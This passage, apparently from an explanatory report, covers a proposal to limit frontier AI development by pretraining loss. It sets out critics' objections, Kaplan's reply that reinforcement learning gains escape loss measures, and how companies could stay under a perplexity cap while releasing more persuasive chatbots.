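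However, the proposal lacks the details that would make it binding. Constantin points out that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen if one didn't. Altman and Brockman say only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the idea as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That criticism will be too harsh if developers agree on a number for the limit and let outsiders check it, but they have not done so yet.

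Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the proposal, publishes Anthropic's own loss figures and agrees that AI must not improve itself without human oversight. But he argues that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because it does not account for the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve problems, write code and be helpful. Lorica gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

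According to Lorica, Kaplan also raises two problems with limiting loss. Companies would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use the time before the next limit to find better ways to train.

In the 2025 *Science* study, the largest gains in persuasiveness came from further training after pretraining and from better prompts. Neither changes the model's pretraining perplexity, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit and still release a much more persuasive chatbot.
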